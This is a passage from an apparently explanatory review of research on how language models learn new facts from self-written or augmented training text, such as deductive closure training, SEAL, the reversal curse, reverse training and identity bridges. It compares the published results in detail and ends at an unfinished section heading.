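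Unlike DCT, SEAL needs labels for training, because its reward depends on human-written reference answers to questions about every training passage. Once the model has learned to write good lists, it doesn't need reference answers for new passages. Neither people nor SEAL itself checks whether individual implications are true, so a false one can be kept if it doesn't make the model's answers to the reference questions worse.

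The researchers suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in the prompt. This would remove the need for human answers, but the reward would depend on how good the model's questions were. Park and colleagues' experience with the New News questions suggests that models of that period would have struggled to write good ones.

In the single-passage experiments, the model also starts afresh for each passage, but a user would want it to keep what it has learned. To test whether it could, the researchers gave one model a sequence of eight passages, updated it after each, and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually but did not collapse. The researchers had done nothing to prevent forgetting, so this result is a baseline for other methods to improve on.

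### Letting the model choose what to write

SEAL's model learns to fill in a prompt that a person wrote. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the prompt too. Their model, Qwen3-8B, proposed a template containing settings such as the learning rate and an instruction for turning a passage into training text. It then applied the template to SQuAD passages, and the researchers rewarded the templates and texts that led to the best answers.

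In one version the model had no record of its earlier attempts, while in another its prompt included an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. Cheong and colleagues started the archive with four entries based on the SEAL experiments, including the rewriting prompt and the long list of implications as the two best. They also ran SEAL's own prompts for comparison. The table gives accuracy on the 200 test passages, with a margin of error of about three points for most figures.

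| Rounds of reward training | Implications (fixed prompt) | Rewriting (fixed prompt) | Own template | Own template with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

Without the archive, the model did about as well as with the plain implications prompt. It settled on writing metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, such as a comparison of photosynthesis to a factory that produces energy. These sentences are varied, but they omit most of the information needed to answer SQuAD questions.

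The version with the archive began at 4.4% because the model chose too high a learning rate. It recovered quickly once the archive included bad templates of this kind as warnings. The model's best template asked for paraphrases in several formats and then a list of implications, which is little more than a combination of the two good prompts the researchers had supplied. None of the model's templates displaced either prompt.

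The templates also became more alike. The similarity of the instructions within a round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to training on only a few winners, which makes the model repeat them, and they suggest rewarding novelty explicitly.

Reward training made the rewriting prompt almost ten points worse over four rounds in this study, whereas it had helped in the SEAL experiments. One likely reason is that Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training text to measure the effect of the generated text alone. The rewrites grew shorter over the rounds. The researchers hypothesize that longer rewrites have more chances to alter a fact, so selection favoured short, safe ones and the model gradually learned to leave things out. They did not test this, and their setup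 also differed from SEAL's in the model, the grader and the number of winners kept per passage. Still, the result is a reason to keep the source text in the training set, as DCT does when it inserts new facts.

### When rewriting is enough

The two main studies appear to contradict each other. Park and colleagues found that self-written questions worked best and paraphrases were ineffective. In the SEAL experiments, before any reward training, the rewriting prompt worked best of the five, and the prompt for questions and answers worked worst.

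The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. SQuAD questions are about details stated in the passage, such as names or dates. A passage contains many of these, so the best training text repeats as many as possible in varied wording. Rewriting does this, but a short list of implications leaves many details out. Most New News questions are about a consequence of a single sentence. A model can paraphrase the definition of addiplication many times without writing that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28, while a set of questions about the definition may well include a similar calculation. The original reversal-curse experiments also fit this pattern, since 30 paraphrases of each fact in the same order did not improve answers to the reversed questions.

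Cheong and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that the implications relied on the passage to supply the stated facts. Without the passage in the training text, and before any reward training, the implications prompt scored 20.3%, about half its score in the SEAL experiments, while rewriting scored 50.3%, almost the same as in those experiments. The studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

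The poor result for questions in the SEAL experiments probably has more to do with how few there were. Park and colleagues used 1,024 conversations for one sentence of news. In SEAL's single-passage setting, the model wrote one set of questions for a whole passage, which can't have covered much of it. A cleaner experiment would train models on equal amounts of each kind of text and then test them on both stated facts and consequences.

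For DCT, this means that implications and restatements are not substitutes for each other. Someone who wants a model to recall a document and reason from it should probably train on implications and restatements in separate examples. The implications may not help on a test of recall alone. In Cheong and colleagues' experiments, the best template the model wrote for itself combined the two and scored 45.1% on SQuAD, compared with 50.3% for rewriting alone.

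## What the model can infer about the facts it wrote about

Akyürek and colleagues used reversed and multi-hop questions to test what a model trained with DCT can infer from newly learned facts. DCT treats these seed facts as true in both tests, so the scores depend on which consequences the model writes and how well it learns from them.

### Reversed questions

The reversal test uses three sets of facts from Berglund and colleagues. One pairs real celebrities with their parents. The other two describe invented people, one set with the person first and the other with the description first. Akyürek and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each fact in one order, then tested it on both orders. They compared DCT with ordinary fine-tuning and with the earlier method of training on continuations.

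| Order in the training text | Method | Same order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | Fine-tuning | 95.3% | 2.2% |
| Child, then parent | Continuations | 57.3% | 7.1% |
| Child, then parent | DCT | 87.9% | 48.3% |
| Person, then description | Fine-tuning | 83.7% | 3.7% |
| Person, then description | Continuations | 54.3% | 27.0% |
| Person, then description | DCT | 81.3% | 10.7% |
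| Description, then person | Fine-tuning | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Description, then person | Continuations | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| Description, then person | DCT | 99.7% | 15.7% |

DCT helped most on the parent set, which has 1,000 questions, raising the reversed score from 2.2% to 48.3%. Scores on the other two sets rose by only 7 and 13 points, and the evidence for those gains is weaker. Each set has 300 questions, but they cover only 30 facts from Berglund and colleagues' data, with ten phrasings of each question, so the gains equal about two and four facts.

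Akyürek and colleagues write that DCT did not significantly hurt performance in the original order. This is true of the two description sets, but the score on parents fell by 7.4 points, or 74 more wrong answers in 1,000, which is too large a drop to be explained by the choice of questions.

Training on continuations beat DCT on one set of questions, the reversed ones for which the training text gave the person first. The model trained on continuations answered 27.0% of these correctly, compared with 10.7% for DCT. But its score on questions in the original order dropped from 83.7% to 54.3%, so its average over both orders was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

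Akyürek and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible reason is that in this variant the original statement comes before the continuation. If the statement is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and the continuation begins with her name, the name directly follows the description, as the reversed question requires. A continuation of a description-first statement is unlikely to repeat the description, and the method scored only 1.0% on that set.

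### Written reversals and correct answers

The model's scores on reversed questions do not rise with the number of reversals it wrote in each set, although they should if DCT works by putting reversed sentences into the training data.

| Order in the training text | Seeds reversed in writing | Reversed questions answered | Answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 22% | 48.3% | The child's name |
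| Description, then person | 43% | 15.7% | The description |
| Person, then description | 6% | 10.7% | The person's name |

The model wrote the most reversals for description-first facts but answered fewer than a sixth of the questions about them. For parents, it answered more than twice as many questions as the reversals it wrote seem to account for.

The type of answer explains part of this. To reverse a description-first fact, the model has to produce a whole description, and Akyürek and colleagues accepted only an exact match, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For example, a person checking the generated text would count "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" as a reversal, but a model that learned this sentence could still fail because the expected answer begins "the director of".

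### Reversing every fact by rule

For a useful comparison, Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on texts about the same invented people and added a backwards copy of every text. In their method, reverse training, the model learns the backwards text almost as a second language alongside English. The test questions are in ordinary English.

In one version, a program finds the names in a text and reverses the word order while keeping each name intact. A sentence saying that Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer then begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "was Cruise". In another version, the program cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the segments but not the words inside them.

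| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With backwards copies, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With backwards copies, random segments intact | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Each column gives the score on reversed questions about facts that the original text stated only in the opposite order. Scores on questions in the original order hardly changed.

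So Llama-2-7B can answer almost every reversed question that asks for a name, provided that its training text contains the two parts of the fact in the required order. Descriptions are harder even when the program reverses every fact. This makes it possible to estimate what DCT should have scored. Let $c$ be the share of seeds that the model reversed, $f$ the score when every fact has a reversal, and $b$ the score after ordinary fine-tuning. If a written reversal teaches as much as a mechanical one, the expected score is

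$$c f + (1-c)\, b.$$

| Order in the training text | $c$ | $f$ | $b$ | Expected | DCT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then description | 6% | 99% | 3.7% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Description, then person | 43% | 70% | 3.0% | 31.8% | 15.7% |
| Child, then parent | 22% | 100% (assumed) | 2.2% | 23.7% | 48.3% |

These estimates are rough. Golovneva and colleagues accepted an answer if the expected words appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens, which is more lenient than an exact match, and each fact had many backwards copies. Both differences would make the formula overestimate DCT's score, so they could explain the shortfall on descriptions, but not why the model did twice as well as expected on parents.

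The size of the reversed pieces also matters. In tests with a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter model, reversing every word separately left both reversed scores below 3%, presumably because the model learned names and descriptions backwards. Reversing random segments of up to 5 tokens gave 52.3% for names and 10.7% for descriptions. Segments of up to 25 tokens gave 96.3% and 70.7%. The sentences a model writes in DCT avoid this problem because they keep names and descriptions readable.

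DCT's separate statements may help a model identify a person from a single detail, too. Golovneva and colleagues also trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six details such as birth date, university and employer. After reverse training, a model could name the person about 99% of the time when given all six details, but almost never when given only the birth date. The researchers think this happens because the name comes after all the details in a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from them jointly. A DCT implication that links one detail to the person would train the model on that detail alone, though the model would first have to write the implication.

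Reverse training covers every fact, but it uses a fixed rule that can only rearrange what the text already contains, so it could not derive that the capital of Hawking's home country is Moscow.

### Why the score on parents is so high

Several things could have raised the score on parents above the level that the written reversals explain.

The model may have already known some of the answers, since these celebrities are real, even though it scored only 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. That score may underestimate what the model knew, because Llama-2-7B might answer with a parent's name even if it knew the child's. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar tendency in a Gemini model they fine-tuned, which kept choosing names it had been trained to produce. DCT's more varied sentences could have weakened this tendency. Akyürek and colleagues do not report a score for Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning,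 which would help to settle the matter.

The written reversals may also have helped the model with facts it had not reversed. This explanation is less likely because Berglund and colleagues found no such effect when they added facts about other people in both orders, though their data did not include parents.

The 22% figure could also be wrong. About 250 of the hand-checked statements covered two MQuAKE prompts and three kinds of reversal seed, or about 50 per group if divided evenly. With 11 reversals among 50 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 12% to 36%. With 4 among 18, which also rounds to 22%, it is about 6% to 48%. So sampling error could explain much of the gap if the group was small, but probably not if it had 50 statements.

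The results for the description sets are also hard to interpret, because the percentages count statements, not facts. Berglund and colleagues' training data include 30 paraphrases of each of these facts. If DCT used all of them as seeds and reversed each with 6% probability, independently of the others, 84% of the facts would have at least one reversal. A score of 10.7% would then suggest that the model learns very little from a few reversals among many forward statements. If DCT used one seed per fact, 10.7% is about what one would expect. Akyürek and colleagues write only that they used the training examples as seeds.

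A larger sample would give better estimates of coverage, but it would still leave only three sets to compare, which differ in the type of answer and in whether the people are real. It would be more informative to check, for each fact, whether the model wrote a reversal and whether it later answered the question. Comparing facts with and without written reversals within each set would then show how much the writing contributed.

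### A controlled test with nonsense words

Lampinen and colleagues replaced real words with invented ones such as "glon" and "yomp" so that prior knowledge wouldn't be a problem. They also included the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through ordinary fine-tuning, in the prompt, and through augmented fine-tuning, and compared the results.

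The tests covered several kinds of inference:

- Reversed comparisons, such as whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The model learned 100 comparisons, each in ten training examples with different introductory words.
- Syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. There were 69 training examples, and each question had six possible answers.
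- A system of categories. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense. They wrote the facts up as 2,200 short articles in the style of an encyclopedia, plus some questions and answers.

The category system allowed harder questions because its facts were connected. If gruds (dogs) are a type of abmes (mammals), then abmes include gruds. If abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony. The wrong options were true of something else in the system, so the model could not find the answer just by recognising a familiar phrase.

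For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, without showing it the options.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Facts in the prompt | Augmented fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of invented celebrities | Near zero | Near perfect | Similarly high |
| Reversed comparisons | Weakest | Somewhat better | Better still |
| Separate syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
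| Reversals and syllogisms in the category system | Weakest, though reversals were above chance | Better | Often the best |
| Held-out categories | Poor | Hardly better | Still difficult |

Augmented fine-tuning improved performance on both reversals and syllogisms, and it often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. It also helped with reworded questions about facts the model had seen directly. A second Gemini model of a different size improved too. Neither model could have known the nonsense facts beforehand, so these results are stronger evidence than the DCT reversal scores that training on written inferences can teach a model to give the answers later.

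Ordinary fine-tuning also produced some correct inferences. On the separate syllogisms, the model may have succeeded through word association. After reading "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", it could assign a higher probability to "All X include Z" without following the logic. The same shortcut would give wrong answers to many other syllogisms, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

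In the category system, a model with ordinary fine-tuning may have inferred some reversals from other facts, so strict reversals are a cleaner test. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the advantage of augmented fine-tuning on strict reversals mostly to exact copies of the test questions in the augmented training text.

The method can still be useful. VentureBeat quotes an example from Lampinen in which a company document describes XYZ as an internal tool for analysing data, and an employee later asks which internal tools exist for data analysis. If the augmented text contains the answer in that form, the employee gets what they need.

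#### Categories with only one known fact

The hardest questions were about categories for which the training text gave only one fact, the broader category they belong to. For example, a model might learn only that gruds are abmes, and then have to infer the rest from the facts it learned about abmes. In the ordinary syllogism questions, other facts about gruds could provide more clues.

Even placing the facts in the prompt barely helped with these questions. One reason may be that, for the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts made the model less accurate. Some facts appeared in several documents, but a fact that appeared in only one would be left out seven times out of eight. If that was the only fact about a category, the model would have nothing from which to infer the answer. The sampling can't explain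 why the questions stayed hard after augmented fine-tuning, for which all the documents were available.

Nonsense words may also have put the prompt at a disadvantage. In preliminary tests, Gemini did worse on invented celebrities described in the prompt when the researchers gave them nonsense names. Fine-tuning could make these words more familiar, so augmented fine-tuning's lead over the prompt might be smaller with ordinary words.

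#### Who wrote the inferences

Lampinen and colleagues say they prompted "an LM" to produce the augmentations but don't name it. If it was Gemini 1.5 Flash, the experiment resembles DCT, in which a model learns from its own inferences. If it was a stronger model, some of the improvement may have come from inferences that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have written. The high scores when the facts were in the prompt suggest that Gemini 1.5 Flash could have written many of those inferences, but they don't show that it did.

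The scoring method also favours the fine-tuned models, because choosing the most probable of a few answers is easier than producing the answer unaided. When Chaudhry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to list every valid answer to questions about a similar category system, augmented fine-tuning did poorly until they added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct lists.

#### Procedures instead of facts

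Lampinen and colleagues also ran exploratory tests on an invented mathematical procedure, loosely modelled on finding a derivative. For example, it turns $b^x$ into $x^b$ and replaces "sin" with "meep". The model learned from worked examples and then had to apply the rules to new combinations of functions. When there were only a few examples, it did better with them in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

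The researchers then used a program to add a short note before each answer that identified the kinds of function involved. The notes improved fine-tuning on eight examples and had less effect with four. Similar notes written by a language model did not help, although the researchers had not tuned the prompt for writing them. Putting the program's notes after the answers did not help either. The notes probably worked by getting the model to reason before it answered at test time, so this experiment gives little reason to expect that DCT would teach a model new procedures.

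### Combining a new fact with old knowledge

In Lampinen and colleagues' syllogisms, the training text contains both facts that the model has to combine. MQuAKE is closer to the situation of a user updating a model, because its questions also require knowledge the model already had. Akyürek and colleagues inserted between 10 and 1,000 false facts at a time and used three multi-hop questions for each.

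The experiments compared deductive closure training (DCT) with ordinary fine-tuning, training on continuations, and two specialised methods, MEMIT and MeLLo. MEMIT inserts facts by changing selected weights. MeLLo leaves the weights unchanged and stores the new facts in an external memory, from which the model retrieves them when it answers. DCT used plain implications, correlative implications (for which the model first lists related facts it already knows), or both.

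| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 9.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Continuations | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| DCT, plain implications | 20.0% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7% | 29.4% | 25.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
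| DCT, both | 30.0% | 35.6% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The figures are averages of three runs, except those for 1,000 edits, which come from one. With 50 edits or fewer, the standard errors of the DCT scores are about four to seven points, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

Correlative implications did better than plain ones at every number of edits tested. Akyürek and colleagues write that combining the two kinds improved on either alone on average, but in their own figures correlative implications alone average 24.6% across the five settings and the combination averages 23.1%. The combination did better than correlative implications alone with 20, 100 and 1,000 edits and worse with 10 and 50.

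#### Why recalled facts help

Suppose the inserted fact is that Stephen Hawking was born in Russia, and the test question asks for the capital of the country where he was born. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model may be able to recall both this fact and Russia's capital but still fail to combine them. With the correlative prompt, DCT has the model recall the capital first and combine the two facts in context, then trains it on the result. Because this inference is made before the test question is asked, the model only has to recall the result, and a correct answer does not show that it has learned to combine facts in its weights.

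Plain implications can also contain recalled facts, but in the hand-checked sample, correlative implications added knowledge from outside the seed about 1.4 times as often. Scores on MQuAKE rose by factors of 1.3 to 2.1. The two measures roughly agree, although the sample was small and the prompt's worked example resembles the test questions. Recalled facts can also lead to errors, as when the model wrote that Chauncey Billups was born in Finland.

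#### The fall with more edits

The score for correlative implications fell from 41.7% with 10 edits to 12.3% with 1,000. That was 0.9 points above MeLLo, too small a lead to mean much in a single run. Plain implications did worse than MeLLo. Using both kinds gave a clearer lead of four points, or about 120 of the 3,000 questions.

Akyürek and colleagues do not identify the cause of the fall. One possibility is interference, since all the edits and their consequences share the same small set of trainable weights. The results of the two specialised methods fit this explanation. MeLLo, which keeps the facts outside the model, lost only about a quarter of its score between 10 and 1,000 edits, while MEMIT, which stores them in the weights, lost nearly all of it. Ordinary fine-tuning showed no steady decline, but its scores started too low for one to be visible.

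DCT's recalled facts could also conflict with other edits, because the model writes the consequences of each seed separately, using what it had learned before the edits. Suppose one edit makes Russia Hawking's home country and another moves Russia's capital to a different city. The model will still write that the capital of Hawking's home country is Moscow, and it will be trained on that outdated answer. This can happen more often when a user changes more facts at once. Including related edits in the prompt would reduce the problem, much as Lampinen and colleagues' global prompt lets the model draw on the rest of the training text, but Akyürek and colleagues did not test this.

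Even with ten edits, the best version of DCT got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with DCT's training, since a model of this size can fail a multi-hop question because it lacks the older fact or cannot follow the question. A test with the edits in the prompt would have measured how often this happens, but Akyürek and colleagues report no such score for Llama-2-7B.

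## Whether the gain reaches facts for which nothing was written

In the tests of reversed and multi-hop questions, Akyürek and colleagues apparently used every fact as a seed, so the model could write about each one. The scores therefore can't show whether training on written reversals teaches a model to reverse other facts too. DCT might only store more sentences, in which case the model can answer in both orders only because it trained on both.

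The two possibilities lead to different results on a fact that the model learns in only one order. Suppose a model trains on thousands of facts in both orders and also learns that Tom's mother is Ruth, always in that form. If it has learned to reverse facts, it should be able to name Ruth's child. If it has only stored sentences, it should do no better on this question than a model trained without reversals.

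The earlier estimate of DCT's reversal scores assumed that the model only stores the reversals it is trained on, so it gave facts without a written reversal the same score as ordinary fine-tuning, 2.2%. If the model instead learned a general rule from the written reversals, those facts would score higher. They would have to score about 34% to account for DCT's surprisingly high 48.3% on the parent questions. Experiments that deliberately leave some facts unreversed give little support for transfer that large.

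(On CREAK, DCT did improve the model's verdicts on claims about which it had written nothing. But most of that gain probably came from learning the task.)

### Showing the model other facts in both orders

Berglund and colleagues built such a test into their original data. They divided their invented celebrities into three groups of 30. The training text gave the name first for one group, the description first for another, and both orders, in separate documents, for the third. With 30 paraphrases in each order, the third group supplied 1,800 of the 3,600 documents. They never tested the model on this group. They included it so that the model could learn that such facts appear in both orders and apply the pattern to the other 60 people.

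The model did not do so, and its reversal scores for the other two groups were the 0.0% and 0.1% reported earlier. The researchers also tried 100 people per group and 100 paraphrases, for 40,000 documents in total. In a single run with the smallest GPT-3 model, both reversal scores were 0.0%.

Berglund and colleagues describe this as a failure of meta-learning. In ordinary text, "B is A" is more likely to appear if "A is B" does, because writers vary their word order. A model that had learned this pattern would give "B is A" a higher probability after training on "A is B". Pretraining text must contain far more facts stated in both directions than any fine-tuning set, so if examples alone were enough to teach the rule, there should be little reversal curse left for DCT to fix.

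Another of their experiments suggests that fine-tuning can teach general patterns. Llama-1 models learned from examples how to follow new instructions, but only when the instructions gave the question and answer in the same order as the examples. The researchers trained the models on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, and for 1,000 of these the training data also included the question followed by its answer. They then asked the remaining 100 questions. The models got over 80% right when the instructions put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"). When the instructions put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"), the models got less than 7% right, which the researchers attribute to chance.

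Thirty or 100 two-way facts may also be too few, but the models in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) saw far more and still failed on reversals missing from their training data. These transformers were trained from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, together with the reversals of 19,800 of them. An eighth of the training sequences contained both orders side by side. The models scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, even though they could recall trained facts in the original order and reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

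The researchers then put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, and the models answered the held-out questions very well. This was a best case, because the researchers chose the document, whereas a real system would have to find it. The models also had to learn how to use such documents. Without the training sequences that contained both orders, they scored only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt.

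### Written inferences for one set of facts but not another

Researchers supplied the reversals in these controls. Chaudhry and colleagues tested text closer to DCT's, in which a language model writes inferences from the facts. They generated two sets of facts about invented categories, similar to the category system described earlier. Each set had 350 categories and 7,140 training documents. The sets shared no names, and five of every seven categories had a different type of property in the second set, such as an ability instead of an attribute.

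The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the documents from both sets but generated augmentations only for the first. They did this with the whole dataset in the prompt, as in Lampinen and colleagues' global prompt. They also gave both the augmented model and the ordinary fine-tuned one a round of reinforcement learning on questions about the first set, without letting either model reason before answering.

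On the first set, augmentation helped with strict reversals. On the second set, it gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on any kind of question, including strict reversals. The storage account predicts this result. It is the most direct evidence on whether the gain reaches facts for which nothing was written, because the facts, the model and the training run were otherwise the same.

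The augmentations came from a more capable teacher model, but that probably isn't a good reason to still think DCT teaches a rule. A more capable model should write more correct inferences, which should make any rule easier to learn. A model's own sentences might conceivably teach it something that a teacher's do not, but nothing in the experiment suggests this.

A second complication is that questions about the two sets began with different prefixes, which the researchers added to stop a reasoning model from mixing up the sets. If the augmented model saw the same prefixes, it might have learned to treat the sets as separate tasks. However, the gain from the researchers' own method carried over from one set to the other despite the prefixes.

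### Reasoning before answering

That method trains the model to reason in writing before it answers. The teacher model, which had the correct answers, first wrote example reasoning for ten questions. The researchers discarded any reasoning that didn't reach those answers. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to 974 prompts about the first set. The model had no practice reasoning about the second set.

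The reasoning model did about as well on the second set as on the first. On syllogisms from the first set, it came close to a model with all the training documents in its prompt. This makes sense, because a model that writes "gruds are abmes" and then "abmes are rony" has both facts in its context, where it can combine them easily. The habit of recalling facts before answering carried over to the second set, and it is useful whatever the facts are.

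The second set, which tested strict reversals, was harder. The reasoning model did better on it than the augmented one but stayed well below in-context learning. The model can't get the answer by recalling facts about the thing in the question, because it needs the name it is looking for to recall the one relevant fact.

Chaudhry and colleagues studied this problem more closely with 120 of the invented celebrities. The training text presented 30 of them in both orders, 60 with the name first and 30 with the description first. They trained the reasoning on half of the 60 name-first celebrities and tested the model on the other half. The failure of ordinary fine-tuning on these celebrities, reported earlier, therefore repeats the two-way control on a much newer model.

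The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by guessing names and checking them, a strategy the researchers call generate-and-verify. Asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards. It went through more than twenty people in this way before it came to Dominic Mullins, whose description matched. Bayes' rule explains why this can work:

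$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) \propto p(\text{name})\; p(\text{description} \mid \text{name}).$$

The left side is the reversed question, which the model can't answer directly. The right side only requires the model to produce the name as a guess and then recall the description that goes with it, which is the order it saw in training. To make the guesses possible, the researchers had also trained the model to output random names from the list of 120.

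The search is weakest at checking candidates. In the same example, the model credited two different people with the same series of detective novels and briefly gave one person's restaurant chain to another. Even a low error rate adds up over a long search. If the model wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect names, it will reject all 22 of them only 64% of the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt was low but rose with more attempts. The search also depends on a short list of candidates and would be slow if the answer could be anyone the model knows about.

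Reasoning therefore extends to new facts without reversing anything in the weights, and the model has to repeat the search each time someone asks.

### Why the reverse direction stays empty

Ma and colleagues proved that in a simplified transformer, training in one direction teaches nothing about the other. Suppose that the training data consist of couples $(a_i, b_i)$ and that each fact has the form "$a_i$'s husband is $b_i$". The model has one layer and always pays equal attention to the person and the relation. Its predictions then depend on a single table of weights $W$, in which $W_{y,x}$ measures how strongly the input $x$ supports the answer $y$. They represent "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so that the model starts with the right idea of how the two relations are connected. When the question is who $b$'s wife is, the score for answering $a$ is

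$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_{a,b} - W_{a,\text{husband}}\big).$$

By Theorem 3.3, this score is the same for every $a$ after training on the husbands alone. The model has learned weights from wives to husbands, but the weights from husbands to wives stay at zero, so the right wife scores no higher than the others.

The reason is that gradient descent prefers simple solutions. Many tables would fit the training data, and under the theorem's assumptions, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). With a single couple, and leaving out the relation, the table is roughly

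$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the 1 is the learned link from wife to husband and $x$ is the link back. Its nuclear norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$. Storing the reverse link would cost something and wouldn't improve the fit, so the model doesn't store it.

A symmetry argument extends Ma and colleagues' result to a case they don't consider, in which some couples also have written reversals. A wife whose fact has no reversal never appears in the training data as a correct answer, so swapping two such wives in the list of possible answers leaves the training problem unchanged. The theorem assumes that the problem has a single best solution, which must therefore give both women the same score on every question. So in this model, no number of reversed facts about other couples can help identify which of the remaining women is Bob's wife.

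#### A remedy without reversed statements

Their proposed remedy is to add sentences that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which table is simplest. In the example with one couple, the bridge adds two more ones:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

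The nuclear norm is now about 2.24 when $x = 0$ but only 2 when $x = 1$, so the simplest table includes the link back. This is how the one-layer transformer in their proof overcomes the reversal curse.

In a real language model, the plain version of the bridge did not work. Llama-3.2-1B reversed the facts only when the researchers rewrote the sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and it did best when they repeated each original fact six times. This gave the 50% accuracy mentioned earlier. The result depended a lot on the details:

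- With numbers of one token in place of names, accuracy was close to 100%. With names of three tokens, it fell to 10%.
- The model also learned to copy the name in the question and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. It learned this faster than it learned the reversals.
- Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small.

The identity bridge needs no reversed statements, and a simple template can produce the bridge sentences, so no model has to infer anything. But every fact still needs its own bridge sentence, and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" comes fairly close to stating the reversal, with "Alice's husband" standing in for Bob. The identity bridge is better seen as an easily produced kind of augmentation than as evidence that a model can learn to reverse facts for which nothing was written.

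### One fact or two entries

Some training objectives do enable models to reverse facts that the training text gives in only one order. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied two of them. Masked language modelling hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. The other objective, which suits ordinary left-to-right models, puts a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence, so the model may have to predict the first name when the rest of the fact is already in its context.

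| Facts | Masked language modelling | Blanked copy in front | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The figures are scores on reversals that were missing from the training data. Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%, although the data included many other facts in both orders. The last column shows the scores without the requirement mentioned earlier, that the model predict the first entity. Hiding the first name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the model predict who the director is, so these objectives in effect create a reversed question for every fact. Their scores don't show that practice on some facts carries over to others.

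Even then, the model might have stored each fact once, in a form it could use in both directions. To look for signs of this, Coda-Forno and colleagues took 20 facts and compared the internal state from which the model answers the forward question with the state from which it answers the reversed one. The two states were far apart.

The two states could still have differed in a consistent way, much as the step from "man" to "king" in some models resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". To test this, the researchers subtracted one state from the other and trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. The classifier could not tell a reversal from an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model, and in the masked language model it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. Both results suggest that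 the models store a fact and its reversal separately. However, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible.

Theoretical work on masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, is consistent with this. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, in a one-layer model the support that a word B gives to the answer A is $\alpha\, Y_{A,B}$, where $\alpha$ is the model's attention to B and the weight $Y_{A,B}$ does not depend on the words' positions in the sentence. Training the model to fill in a hidden A in "A is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same weight later to complete "B is". Since $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are still separate weights, the model learns both directions because masked training on one sentence raises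 both, whereas ordinary training on "A is B" raises only one.

### When a rule does carry over

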